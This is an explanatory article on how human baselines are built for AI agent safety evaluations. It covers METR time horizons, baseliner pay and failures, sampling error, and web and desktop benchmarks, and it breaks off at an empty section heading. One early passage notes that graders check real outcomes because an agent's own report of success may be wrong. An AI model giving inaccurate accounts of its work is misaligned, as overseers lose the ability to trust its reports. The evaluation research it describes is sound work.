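# Human baselines for AI agent safety evaluations

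## What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the tasks of an AI evaluation, under stated conditions. An agent is an AI model together with its scaffold (many developers say "harness"), the software that supplies the model's prompts, its view of the environment and the actions it can take, such as browsing or running code. Researchers collect baselines because an agent's score means little alone. An agent that completes 70% of a set of office tasks may be better than most office workers or worse than nearly all of them. Safety evaluators use human baselines to judge, for example, whether an agent can break into a computer system as well as a professional, or whether dishonest websites fool it more easily than they fool human shoppers.

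### The parts of an agent evaluation

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators run several trials because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader is the logic that scores each attempt. A good grader checks what actually happened instead of relying on the agent's account. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks the database for the reservation.

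An agent's reported success rate depends on how many trials are counted and how they are combined. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its trials will succeed in all of three trials about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed), and in at least one of them about 98% of the time. Baseliners, the people researchers recruit to attempt the same tasks, often get a single try, so a fair comparison has to start from the agent's single-try rate.

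The score also depends on both the model and the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the model scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort with a scaffold that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing. At the same effort, it scored 98.6% with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The human players were the same throughout, so whether GPT-6 Astra fell well short of people at these games depended on the scaffold.

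### What the human numbers are for

Some evaluators use human performance to measure how difficult a task is. On each level of ARC-AGI-3, the agent's score is the number of moves a human reference player needed divided by the number the agent needed, then squared (with the ratio capped at 1.15). If the person took 10 moves and the agent took 100, the agent scores 1% for that level. Time horizons also rely on human performance, expressing an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured in the time skilled humans take. Both methods need the same sort of person to set the baseline throughout, and it matters less whether those people are brilliant or ordinary.

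A claim that agents match or exceed people depends mostly on which people they are compared with, and choosing a different group can reverse it.

A human baseline can also inform the decision to hand a task to an agent. Somebody who lets an agent renew a subscription, or a firm that lets one triage security alerts, wants to know whether this raises or lowers the risk. The right comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work, under the conditions in which they would do it. An agent that spots malicious emails better than the general public could still increase the risk for a company whose trained staff do that job now.

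This last use also involves susceptibility, which is how often a person or an agent does what the maker of a deceptive or manipulative element wants them to do. It is different from capability, which is whether the agent can do the task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, draws a related distinction between what a system can do and what it will tend to do, its "propensities", and leaves measuring propensities to other work. An agent can pass on capability and fail on susceptibility in the same trial, for example by booking exactly the right flight but also accepting the travel insurance that the site had ticked in advance. A single success rate hides this difference, and a high human score on the booking doesn't show how many people would have unticked the box. Experiments with dark patterns (interface designs that steer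 users into choices against their own interests or intentions) therefore need human baselines for both susceptibility and capability.

### An older quarrel over "superhuman" scores

Researchers in language processing had this argument before agents were common. *SuperGLUE* (2019) introduced a set of English language-understanding tasks on which the reference models scored nearly 20 points below people. Four years later, the human baseline ranked eighth on the overall leaderboard, and many took this as evidence that models had superhuman ability.

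In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the human scores used to judge language systems had been obtained. On a task of yes-or-no questions, people had answered 100 items, about 3% of the test set used for the systems. Pay across the tasks ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was unreported for one task. One human score was a majority vote among annotators, and another was an average of individual scores. Some of the official answers were wrong or ambiguous, which lowers human scores more than those of a system that has learned the dataset's statistical quirks. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported neither the claim that systems were superhuman nor the claim that humans were still ahead.

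The systems in that dispute are long obsolete, but the complaint about the human side of the comparison still applies. It is essentially a list of facts that should have been reported with the human score.

### A baseline as a full claim

Written out, a baseline is a sentence with six blanks:

> People from population P, with tools T, time B, incentives I and instructions N, achieved this score on tasks drawn from D.

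The statement "Humans score 81%" omits all six. There is now decent evidence on how much most of these omissions matter.

The clearest evidence on time and instructions comes from tests of vision models. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had people answer questions about images and varied only how long the image stayed up and whether the question came before or after it. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than the first group and 6 scored higher than the second. Knowing the question in advance raised accuracy by 5.2 points for people with time to look but only 1.8 points for people without it, so adding a fixed number of points to a published baseline can't correct for time pressure. The study used single questions,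 and the effect may differ in size for agent tasks, but it is hard to see why tasks with more steps would be less sensitive to time.

Deciding which tools to allow in a human baseline is harder now that the obvious tool is another AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building software for a simulated business user, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and let them use an AI coding assistant. Its human baseline therefore measures a person working with Claude Opus 4.8. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in designing experiments, gave people and agents the same AI model to write code but forbade the people any AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Both choices seem right for their purpose, but a reader who saw only the term "human baseline" would assume that both measure the same kind of thing. Burnell and colleagues ask that people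 and agents get identical instructions, response formats and tools. They concede that scoring whole systems this way is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

Players in the *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) baseline received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The bonus unintentionally led a few of them to abandon hard games quickly and look for easy ones. The researchers attributed this to a misreading of the payment scheme and excluded those sessions. Excluding them is defensible, but it means the baseline describes only the people who tried, a narrower group than everyone who took part.

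A human baseline can mislead when the people and the agents did different tasks. *CogArena* (2026), a set of psychology experiments for agents, takes nearly all its human figures from published studies instead of testing people on its own versions. Its picture-recognition items are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would probably score above the borrowed figure, and comparing agents with that figure makes them look better than they should. The answer format is also part of the task. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options on items they had cut down to two choices, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

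A subtler problem is how tasks are selected. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3, and a game was eligible only if at least two of them finished it. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore correct, but a typical person could still fail many of them.

### Average, expert, best, crowd

The last thing to specify is the population, and proposals differ enormously. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* used 24 baseliners who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently been at places such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before they began.

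Even after choosing the population, evaluators have to combine many people's attempts into one number, and the six-part sentence doesn't specify how. The baseline can vary widely depending on the method, as an invented example shows. Five members of the public attempt the same ten tasks, each with one correct answer, and get 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 right. At least three of the five are correct on seven of the tasks, and at least one is correct on every task. Three specialists attempt the same tasks and average nine right. An agent gets seven right.

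| "Human" score | Value | The agent, at 70%, is |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual | 60% | above |
| Crowd, by majority vote | 70% | level |
| Best single performer | 80% | below |
| Average expert | 90% | below |
| Solved by anyone in the crowd | 100% | below |

Every row accurately describes the same afternoon's work. The average individual is the natural reference when an ordinary user would otherwise do the task, and the expert is the natural reference when the claim is about professional work. A pooled crowd's score measures the group's performance rather than any one person's, and it can be higher than most members' scores because their errors partly cancel.

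A baseline set by the best performer needs the most careful interpretation, because a maximum tends to rise with the number of people who try. "Better than the best human" is therefore a weaker claim about five people than about five hundred, and Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to quantify. *TasteVal* goes further and takes the best human attempt on each task separately, with at least two experts per task. This produces a composite expert whose weaker attempts never count, which is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the third. ARC-AGI-3 takes a middle course by ranking the players who completed a level by number of moves and using the upper-median player, so its baseline excludes people who got stuck.

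Results depend on which humans the agents are compared with. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) ranked AI agents among 29 competing teams of data scientists, on a scale where 1.0 is the best performance. An agent running on Claude Code scored 0.553 in retail banking and 0.573 in manufacturing, somewhere near the middle of the field and well short of the leading teams. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared agents with people in software reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The researchers distrusted participants' own descriptions of their expertise, so they picked the top humans by how fast they earned points. They then ran a non-inferiority test to check whether the agents were practically no worse than this group, which here meant within one point on the scoring rubric. On one program, the leading agents averaged 5.20 against 6.70 for the top humans,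 outside the margin. On the other, they averaged 5.07 against 5.50. The agents would presumably have looked better on both programs against the average participant.

An expertise mismatch occurs when the people tested differ in skill or context from the people the claim is about. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests, that developers' reports may describe a model as "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Differences in context are easier to miss than differences in skill. A senior engineer who has never seen a codebase will work more slowly in it than the colleague who maintains it. TasteVal includes a paid reading period to try to close that gap. The effect of a mismatch depends on how the baseline is used. If the baseliners are weaker than the people in the claim, a test for dangerous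 hacking ability will flag a model as dangerous too early, while a test of whether to delegate work to a model will make delegation look safer than it is.

### How many attempts

Suppose all of that is settled. The number is still an estimate from a limited set of attempts, and human attempts are expensive, so the set is often small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a success rate p over n independent attempts:

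SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A 95% confidence interval runs about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For a success rate of 70%:

| Attempts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.4 points | 54% to 86% |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 65% to 75% |

Ten times as many attempts reduce the error by a factor of only about three. With 30 attempts, the true success rate could still be anywhere from slightly better than a coin toss to very reliable. The difference between two success rates is even less certain, because both have error, and the errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If an agent scores 70% and people score 60%, with 30 independent attempts each, the gap is 10 percentage points, give or take 24. With 300 attempts each, it is 10 points, give or take about 8, which just excludes zero. The ten-task example above was too small to distinguish any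 two adjacent rows of its table.

The figures for 30 attempts may themselves be unreliable. They come from a method that relies on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that method with fewer than a few hundred data points. If all 30 attempts succeeded, for example, the formula would give an error of exactly zero.

The attempts in a human baseline are also not fully independent. Three hundred attempts usually come from something like ten people doing thirty tasks each, so one strong baseliner or one broken task affects many results. Miller found that accounting for related questions could make a model's standard error more than three times as large as the simple formula gives. If clustering by person and task tripled the standard error of a human baseline, those 300 attempts would give about as much precision as 33 independent ones.

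## Software tasks timed with paid professionals

The best-known time horizons come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, which times skilled people on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the time horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the resulting chart has helped win support for slowing AI development. They point out that its vertical axis shows a statistical estimate, not a physical quantity. That estimate is expressed in the time people take to complete tasks, so errors in the human times directly affect the agents' scores.

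### People, pay and setting

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came mostly from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. In one 56-minute task, the person or agent works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writes a script to do it. The last seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems meant to take eight hours each.

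For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as baseliners. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked on the same software platform as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating, and it discarded HCAST attempts that used a forbidden AI tool. Baseliners earned a bonus for completing a task and another for completing it faster than other baseliners.

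The study used more than 800 human attempts at 148 tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. For another 21 tasks, researchers estimated the time from informal test runs and people's completion times on similar tasks.

METR used different procedures for tasks of different lengths:

| | Single steps | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours |
| Baseliners | METR employees | Outside professionals | Outside professionals |
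| Their goal | Give the right answer | Reach a target score quickly | Get the best score in 8 hours |
| Length assigned to the task | Average of successful times | Average of successful times | Fixed at 8 hours |

On RE-Bench, an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the average. METR dropped five candidate single-step tasks that more than one baseliner had failed, so people look slightly more reliable on the remaining single-step tasks than they would on a fresh set.

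For single steps, the clock started only after the person had read the general instructions, whereas HCAST times include more overhead. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task rated at ten minutes could therefore contain less than five minutes of actual work.

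### From completion times to a time horizon

METR averages the n successful completion times using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. Completion times are roughly log-normal, so people differ by ratios (half as long, twice as long) more than by fixed numbers of minutes. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicted agents' success better than the ordinary mean did.

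Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

> P(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task in human time. The fit gives each agent a time horizon, h, and a value β that describes how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. In the 2025 data, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. If the ratio is five, an agent with a two-hour horizon has a predicted success rate of 80% on 24-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on ten-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

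METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. Tasks that take people the same time can evidently differ a great deal in difficulty for an agent, so the choice of tasks matters as well as the timing.

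Under this formula, the effect of errors in the human times depends on which tasks are misrated. If every task really takes people 50% longer than its rating, every agent's horizon should also be 50% longer, but the doubling time stays the same because all the points on the chart move up by the same factor. If only the long tasks have ratings that are too short, the horizons of recent agents are underestimated more than those of older ones, and the doubling time changes as well.

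### Discarding the failures

Suppose three people attempt a task. One finishes in one hour, another in four, and the third gives up after eight. METR drops the third attempt and rates the task at √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If the third person would eventually have finished, they would have taken more than eight hours, so the rating should be more than ∛(1 × 4 × 8) ≈ 3.2 hours. An agent that succeeds on half of such tasks gets a horizon of two hours, though its horizon should arguably be more than three.

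The longer rating isn't obviously better, though. The third person may have stopped out of boredom, in which case we learn little about the task from the eight hours. Or they may have lacked knowledge the task required, in which case no amount of time would have been enough and there is no completion time to average.

Kwa and colleagues discarded failed human attempts for both practical and principled reasons. Working out how people's chance of success on each task rises with time spent would have taken many more attempts than they could collect. A substantial share of the failures also seemed to have causes that don't apply to agents, such as a baseliner having the wrong expertise for the task or giving up for no clear reason.

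METR's payment scheme was one of the causes. Kwa and colleagues concluded that it had rewarded people for guessing quickly or quitting when a task was long and they were unlikely to finish it, then moving on to an easier one. As a hypothetical example, a $200 bonus for a task that someone has a 20% chance of finishing in five hours is worth $8 an hour. The same bonus for a one-hour task with a 90% chance of success is worth $180 an hour, so that person would do better to guess or quit on the first task and move on to the second.

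The effect is large when METR computes a time horizon for its baseliners as if they were an agent. The result was about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low and warn against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. Such a comparison would suggest that o3, at 110 minutes, had already overtaken experienced professionals.

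They are probably right about that, but the successful times came from the same people under the same pay scheme. People who earn more for speed, and can abandon a task that is going badly, will tend to be quick on the tasks they finish. METR concedes that keeping only the successes makes tasks look shorter than they are, and so understates what agents can do. It has least confidence in the ratings of long tasks, where the human success rate was often below 50%. Tasks that involve guessing are a particular problem, because a person who guesses wrong is dropped from the baseline while an agent that guesses wrong counts as a failure.

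### Contractors and maintainers

METR also ran a small test of expertise mismatch. It took five real issues from one of its own code repositories and split one of them in two. It then compared the time its maintainers (the staff who look after that code) had spent on them with the time outside contractors needed. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would grade a colleague's work, from 0 for something that needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 for something they could accept unchanged. A score of 0.25 meant that the work still needed changes before they could accept it. Contractors attempted four of the resulting six tasks:

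| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1.0 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 9 (second part) | 5 min | 69 min | 1.0 | 14 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The lowest ratio comes from the contractor whose work wasn't yet acceptable, so it is probably too low. Four comparisons on one repository can't establish a ratio for software work in general, but even the smallest gap is far larger than most of the disputed corrections to time horizons.

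Agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The maintainers took five minutes on each of three issues, for which OpenAI's o1 had average scores of about 0.88, 0.85 and 0. o1's time horizon was then 39 minutes, so five-minute tasks should have been easy for it. The contractors took 69 to 93 minutes, which would lead one to expect the mix of success and failure that o1 showed. The oddest case is issue 11, which only required simple comments in ten files, yet none of the three models tested completed it in about 30 runs.

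However, contractors and agents did badly for different reasons. Contractors often had to look up unfamiliar tools and techniques used in the codebase. The agents knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. A contractor's 80 minutes therefore includes time spent learning things the agent already knew, and the match between contractor times and agent success may be partly a coincidence.

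METR accordingly advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for somebody who knows the project. If the ratios in the table held generally, two hours of a contractor's time would correspond to somewhere between 7 and 24 minutes of a maintainer's. A company deciding whether to delegate work to an agent needs the maintainer's time if its own maintainers would otherwise do the work, and the contractor's time if it would otherwise hire a freelancer. The gap is probably smaller for HCAST tasks, because METR designed them to need little background knowledge. METR's baseliners are also probably better engineers than average, which makes its tasks look shorter and offsets some of the effect of not knowing the project.

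A mismatch can also distort the trend, as Kwa and colleagues found when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. Its human times are annotators' estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. METR had contractors try four tasks that annotators had put at under 15 minutes. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes, compared with the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned to tasks in that group. On two tasks in the one-to-four-hour group, contractors took two to three hours, close to the assigned two hours.

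The estimates were therefore much too short for the easy tasks and about right for the harder ones, at least on this sample of six. Older models mostly solve easy tasks, so the short estimates lowered their horizons. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Lowering the older models' horizons made progress look faster. The doubling time was around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, but Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' estimates may account for the gap.

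### Reanalyses in 2026

In a January note on the original paper's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main authors complained that people had begun to read too much precision into the horizons. In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) quantified the uncertainty that comes from the human baselines. METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exactly known. The reanalysis included in its final results the uncertainty from failed attempts, small numbers of attempts, and tasks whose lengths were only estimates.

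Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects short and long tasks to a similar degree would produce this pattern, which suggests that METR's decision to drop the failures mostly changes the length of the horizons. Readers can largely ignore that decision when estimating how fast agents are improving, but not when judging whether an agent can handle a four-hour job.

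Uncertainty about individual human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, even though people differ widely in speed and Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. Some tasks get slow baseliners and others get fast ones, so the errors partly cancel across a suite of more than 200 tasks. Errors in the same direction on every task don't cancel, and ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Hiring a faster or slower group of professionals throughout could plausibly cause such an error, and collecting more attempts from the same group wouldn't reveal it.

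METR tried to match people with suitable tasks, so stronger baseliners may have taken on the harder ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias. If the strongest baseliners did the longest tasks, the time ratings for those tasks are too short relative to the rest, recent agents' horizons are too low, and the real doubling time is shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to find out.

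Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether human time tracks difficulty for AI at all. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 to 30 minutes adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data but never slope downward. They fitted the curve to 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, while also estimating each task's difficulty from the models' performance on it.

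The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that band, the time a task takes people barely predicts whether a model will succeed. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The time people spend reading instructions could partly explain the flat stretch, since it adds minutes to a short task without making it harder for an agent, but Nguyen and Fithian don't test this.

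In a March note on modeling choices, METR (2026) thought it relatively unlikely that letting difficulty for AI differ from baseliners' time would push results outside the existing confidence intervals. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it did so for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These are mostly older systems, so the correction changes the history of the trend more than any claim about current agents. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they find that human time predicts difficulty well across the suite as a whole. They also assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are sound, so their analysis can't validate the baselines themselves.

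Changing the tasks can change the results as much as changing the treatment of the human participants. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its task suite in January, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Outside software engineering, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) computed METR-style horizons for mathematical programming puzzles and concluded that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline, the family of tasks and the mix of attempts available for each model.

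### Measuring against people's own success rates

METR's time horizon uses people to measure how long a task is but doesn't account for how often they succeed at it. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this sets an odd standard for "human-level" performance, because an agent has to succeed half the time at any given length, even when the people who set the length succeeded much less often. METR's baseliners had a fitted success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks.

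The essay proposes a horizon relative to people instead: the longest task on which the agent is still more reliable than the baseliners. Both groups have a logistic curve, so the new horizon is the point at which the curves cross. Writing a for the agent and p for people, and setting the two predicted success rates equal, gives

> log t* = (β_a log h_a − β_p log h_p) / (β_a − β_p)

where t* is the human-relative horizon. People typically have the flatter curve: they fail more than a good agent on short tasks but hold up better on long ones. GPT-5, with an ordinary horizon of 2.3 hours, was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours. At that length, going by the baseliners' 1.5-hour horizon and their 22% success rate at 16 hours, both succeed only a little over a third of the time.

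The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The human-relative measure is reasonable because someone choosing between an agent and a person wants to know which is more likely to succeed, and a fixed 50% threshold doesn't show this.

As the agent's curve flattens toward the human one, the formula's denominator, β_a − β_p, approaches zero and the horizon grows toward infinity. For an agent with an ordinary horizon of four hours and the human curve unchanged, with β_p at about 0.535 (using natural logarithms and hours), the curves cross at about 13,000 hours if the agent's slope is 0.60 and at about five billion hours if it is 0.56. No benchmark with a few hundred tasks can reliably distinguish those two slopes, and no human has attempted a task of either length for METR.

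The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from applying this measure to Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a horizon of more than 800,000 years. In the discussion, the measure's proposer noted that the model's horizon would be 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people did about twice as well as METR's baseliners on the longest tasks.

So the measure needs the data that METR trusts least, which is how often its baseliners failed and why. The essay argues that an imperfect human comparison is better than a 50% threshold with no connection to human performance, and that the date at which agents overtake people at every task length is less sensitive than the horizon itself. It projected that date as September 2026 with the measured baseline, and April 2027 if people succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks. Both projections extend the human curve far beyond the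 longest tasks anyone timed, and the first uses, without correction, a success rate that the bonus scheme had lowered. A new round of baselining, with pay that rewards persistence on hard tasks, would improve this measure more than any refinement of the formula.

### Tasks too long to time

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In October, Nguyen and Fithian thought it would be difficult to extend the suite beyond its longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours.

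METR published an extension the following month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models. The extension added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

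METR probably turned to estimates because long tasks are expensive to time. Four complete attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours. At about $144 an hour, the Google engineer's salary that Kwa and colleagues use for comparison, one task would cost $23,000, and more if some people fail. The 2,529 hours spent on all the 2025 baselines would have covered about 16 such tasks.

When METR has lacked reliable human times for a task, it has used experts' estimates or the time people took when testing whether the task worked. It has come to need these substitutes more often. Estimates supplied the length of about 12% of tasks in the 2025 paper and, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% in the enlarged suite that METR used until the November update, though the two counts may follow slightly different rules.

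An expert's estimate is a prediction of how long people would take, and the SWE-bench Verified annotators were off by a factor of eight on easy tasks. Nobody knows how accurate such predictions are for a task lasting a week. Estimates that are too long would inflate the horizons of agents that solve those tasks and make the recent trend look steeper, while estimates that are too short would make it look flatter. Even if the times were perfect, Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty for AI should keep rising at the same rate with human time on tasks longer than those tested so far. They recommend redrawing their curve whenever METR adds longer tasks, which would test the straight-line assumption but not the accuracy of the estimated times.

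The November update also compares people and models without using time as the unit. Models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. These comparisons don't require estimating a task's length, but the last one uses METR's own researchers as the standard, and they have far more context than the contractors who set the lengths of the software tasks.

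## Web and computer tasks measured against students and annotators

METR hired professionals and used them mainly to measure how long tasks take. Each of the best-known tests of agents that browse the web or operate a desktop instead comes with a human success rate. This is usually a single number that students or paid annotators set years ago, and people still quote it as the level agents have to beat.

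*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023) has 812 tasks, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo, on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a store's administration pages. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo et al., 2024) adds 910 tasks that depend on looking at pictures, such as buying the cheapest red blanket in a category. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) moves from the browser to a whole Ubuntu desktop, with 369 tasks in programs such as the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier et al., 2023) has 466 questions with short factual answers that take browsing, file reading or calculation to find. OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (April 2025) has 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to check but very hard to find.

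| Benchmark | People | Tasks they attempted | Familiarity | Time limit | Pay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 5 computer science graduate students | 170 of 812 | Not stated | Not stated (average time 110 seconds) | Not stated | 78.2% |
| VisualWebArena | 7 college students | 230 of 910 | Several had helped write tasks | Not in main text | Not in main text | 88.7% |
| OSWorld | Computer science students, number not in main text | All 369 | New to the software | Not in main text (median time 112 seconds) | Not in main text | 72.4% |
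| GAIA | Annotators based in the US, number not stated | 623 draft questions, two people each | Same pool wrote the questions | Not stated (typically 6 to 17 minutes) | Paid, rate not stated | 92% |
| BrowseComp | OpenAI's trainers, number not stated | 1,255 of 1,266 | Same pool wrote the questions | Could give up after two hours | Not stated | 25% |

Judging by the papers, none of the groups received formal training in the software. WebArena's students read an introduction, similar to the agents' prompt, that explained the browser and the rules. VisualWebArena's students never attempted tasks they had written themselves, but those who had helped write other tasks knew the websites and the kinds of things the graders checked.

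The number of GAIA annotators can be worked out from their ages. Mialon and colleagues report that 17% were 18 to 25, and that the older age bands held 39%, 26%, 13% and 4%. A group of 23 people would produce exactly those percentages. The paper describes the annotators as non-experts and refers to the robustness of "the average human", but 17% of them had a PhD.

### What the missing points contain

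The human score of 78% reflects simple mistakes as well as the difficulty of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed recordings of their students' work and found that half of the failures came from misreading the request or leaving it unfinished. For example, students gave a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time, gave a customer's name without the email address, or filled in only part of a product form. In the other half, the students took the wrong approach. The score corresponds to 133 successes and 37 failures, so the students would have scored about 89% if they had avoided the first kind of mistake.

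Koh and colleagues saw similar slips. One student put an item in the shopping cart instead of on the wish list. In many shopping tasks, students didn't look through all the candidate pages before deciding which product was cheapest or had the best reviews. When they had to find one image among thousands of posts, they often gave up after 5 to 10 minutes and assumed the task was impossible.

These failures seem to reflect a lack of effort at least as much as a lack of ability, though the two are hard to separate without knowing the pay. Someone who earns the same whether or not they find the cheapest blanket has little reason to open the tenth page of results. A person spending their own money, or an employee whose manager will check the order, might behave differently.

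Unfamiliar software is another cause. *VideoWebArena* (2024) took 74 tasks based on the two earlier benchmarks and had two people attempt each one, one with a tutorial and one without. On the WebArena tasks, people succeeded 82.6% of the time without a tutorial and 93.1% with one. On the VisualWebArena tasks, the figures were 72.7% and 88.6%. The participants were three of the paper's authors. A tutorial seems to raise success by about 10 to 16 percentage points, even for people who build web benchmarks, but the samples are too small to estimate either gain precisely.

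Some tasks are also hard in themselves. OSWorld's students succeeded on about 85% of the tasks that took under a minute, 81% of those that took one to three minutes, and 50% of those that took longer. More than half of their failures were in the last group. However, Xie and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long people took, so a simple task would count as hard if the student got lost in a program they had never opened. They also mention that people often made careless errors in repetitive work such as copying, pasting and editing spreadsheets in bulk.

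With so many possible causes, one would expect different groups of people to get different scores on the same benchmark, and they do. Xie and colleagues had their students attempt 100 WebArena tasks for comparison:

| People | WebArena tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's five graduate students | 170 | 78% |
| VideoWebArena's authors, no tutorial | Part of a set of 74 | 83% |
| OSWorld's computer science students | 100 | 88% |
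| VideoWebArena's authors, with tutorial | Part of a set of 74 | 93% |

The groups did different samples of tasks, which accounts for some of the spread. The two student groups differ by 10 points, plus or minus 9, assuming every attempt is independent. The real uncertainty is larger because each group had so few people. Human performance on WebArena could be anywhere from the high seventies to the low nineties, and people usually quote the lowest figure.

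### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

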